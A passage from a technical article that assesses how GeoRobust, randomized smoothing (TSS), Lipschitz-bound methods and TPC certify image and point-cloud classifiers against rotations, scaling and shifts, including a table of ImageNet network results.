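The other problem, which would remain even if the slope were exact, is that the estimate covers only the box with the lowest centre value. A larger box with a higher centre value may contain a lower value. Suppose the slope never exceeds 5 per unit. In a box with a centre value of 0.3 and a half-width of 0.01, the value can't fall below 0.25, but in one with a centre value of 0.4 and a half-width of 0.1, it could fall to −0.1. A sound program therefore has to compute a lower bound for every box and take the minimum.

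Wang and colleagues assume in their guarantee that the network is Lipschitz continuous. They prove Lipschitz continuity for the rotation and interpolation step, but say that proving it for a specific network is beyond the scope of their paper. They point to earlier work on convolutional networks and vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches). There is little doubt that a Lipschitz constant exists, but the proof requires its value or an upper limit on it.

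They also answer empirically, by comparing GeoRobust with a grid search, which they call the ground truth. On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from *TSS*, the two methods agreed in all five tests. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, both gave 74.8%, compared with the 70.6% that *TSS* had certified. The comparison with *TSS* favors GeoRobust because the 74.8% is an estimate, while the 70.6% is a statistical guarantee. The two figures also seem to describe different classifiers. GeoRobust took 0.18 seconds for an MNIST image, which is too short to classify thousands of noisy copies per angle, so it presumably tested the underlying network without the vote.

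The agreement is less surprising given that GeoRobust was effectively a grid search itself in these tests. Its minimum box size was 1/243 of the range, which allows 243 different samples for a single parameter, and it used 244 on average. For the range of ±10°, the angles were about 0.08° apart. A failure between angles that close seems unlikely when the margin is large, but the method does not rule it out.

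With several parameters, GeoRobust's search does save work, but the grid search becomes a weaker ground truth. Wang and colleagues tested an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 74% accuracy, combining rotations of up to 20°, scaling by up to 10% and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels in both directions. GeoRobust counted 46% of images as verified after about 1,300 samples and 4.5 seconds per image. The grid search also gave 46%, but needed 100,000 samples and about four minutes per image. An even grid of 100,000 samples over four parameters has only about 18 values for each, which leaves more than 2° between neighbouring angles. When only rotation and shifts varied, the grid search found no failure for 49% of images, while GeoRobust counted 46% as verified, so the grid may have missed failures that GeoRobust found.

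Wang and colleagues then applied the same four-parameter test to 18 ImageNet networks, taking 3 to 11 seconds per image. The table gives the results for seven of them as percentages. BeiT, ViT and Swin are vision transformers.

| Network | Accuracy | No failure found | Estimated lower bound positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 64.4 | 10.6 | 9.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 54.0 | 31.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 80.0 | 54.2 | 48.2 |
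| ResNet-152 | 79.4 | 53.8 | 46.2 |
| Swin | 80.2 | 34.6 | 13.2 |
| Large ViT | 83.4 | 49.2 | 40.2 |
| Large BeiT | 85.6 | 65.6 | 58.2 |

The third column needs no assumption about slopes, because any failure the search finds is real, but the fourth depends on the estimate. Wang and colleagues conclude that adding layers improves robustness more than widening them. From 50 to 152 layers, however, the third column barely changes, and the improvement appears only in the estimated bound. ResNet-34 does much worse, but these are ready-made networks that may differ in training as well as depth.

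GeoRobust is thus a fast and strong attack, and the misclassifications it finds can be trusted. It labels an image "verified" when a good search found no misclassification and the observed slopes suggested some margin against one.

### What a proved constant would take

Batten and colleagues can compute an upper limit on the slope of the pixel value function from the interpolation formula, but a large network has no comparably simple formula. Xu (2025) notes in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, and that the standard way to estimate it scales poorly with network size. Xu's method breaks the calculation into smaller parts and gives strict upper bounds for feedforward networks.

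*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) is stricter than GeoRobust on the same issue. It describes a program that certifies robustness to pixel changes, written in a language that lets a computer check the program's correctness. The certifier needs limits on how fast the margin between two classes can change, and it computes sound limits once, after training. The paper rejects an existing efficient method for estimating these limits because its results are not guaranteed to be sound.

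Such a limit could make GeoRobust's search sound. Suppose a network's margin changes by at most 5 per unit of distance between images, and an image moves by at most 20 units per radian of rotation. The margin then changes by at most 100 per radian, or 1.75 per degree. If the margin is above 1 at every tested angle, it stays positive for at least 0.57° on either side of each, so 18 tests are enough to cover a range of 20°. For a large network with ordinary training, the proved limit might be thousands of times higher, as would the number of tests.

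The pixel noise in *TSS* gives a proved constant of $1/\sigma$, which is the most that the vote's $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ can change per unit of distance, for any network. But the noise also means certifying a different classifier, running the network thousands of times per angle and, on ImageNet, losing much of the accuracy. GeoRobust avoids these drawbacks and tests only images that the transformation can produce, without added noise, but it has no proved constant.

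Neither method seems to have a direct successor from 2025 or 2026 for rotated images, but DIRECT is still used. *Global Truncated Loss Minimization for Robust and Threshold-Resilient Geometric Estimation* (2026), which fits geometric models to unreliable data, first shows that the functions it needs to search are Lipschitz continuous, then searches them with DIRECT. On functions without that property, DIRECT alone gave inaccurate results even when only half of the data were outliers.

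*TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) extended the smoothing approach to point clouds, the lists of points in space that a car's laser scanner records. Rotating a point cloud changes the coordinates of each point and involves no pixel grid, so two rotations in a row exactly equal a single one. The angles add when the axis is fixed, and smoothing over the angle then gives a valid radius without a second layer of noise. Angles do not add for rotations about arbitrary axes, so *TPC* again samples rotations and bounds the error between the samples. It certified 69.2% of point clouds for every rotation of up to 10°.
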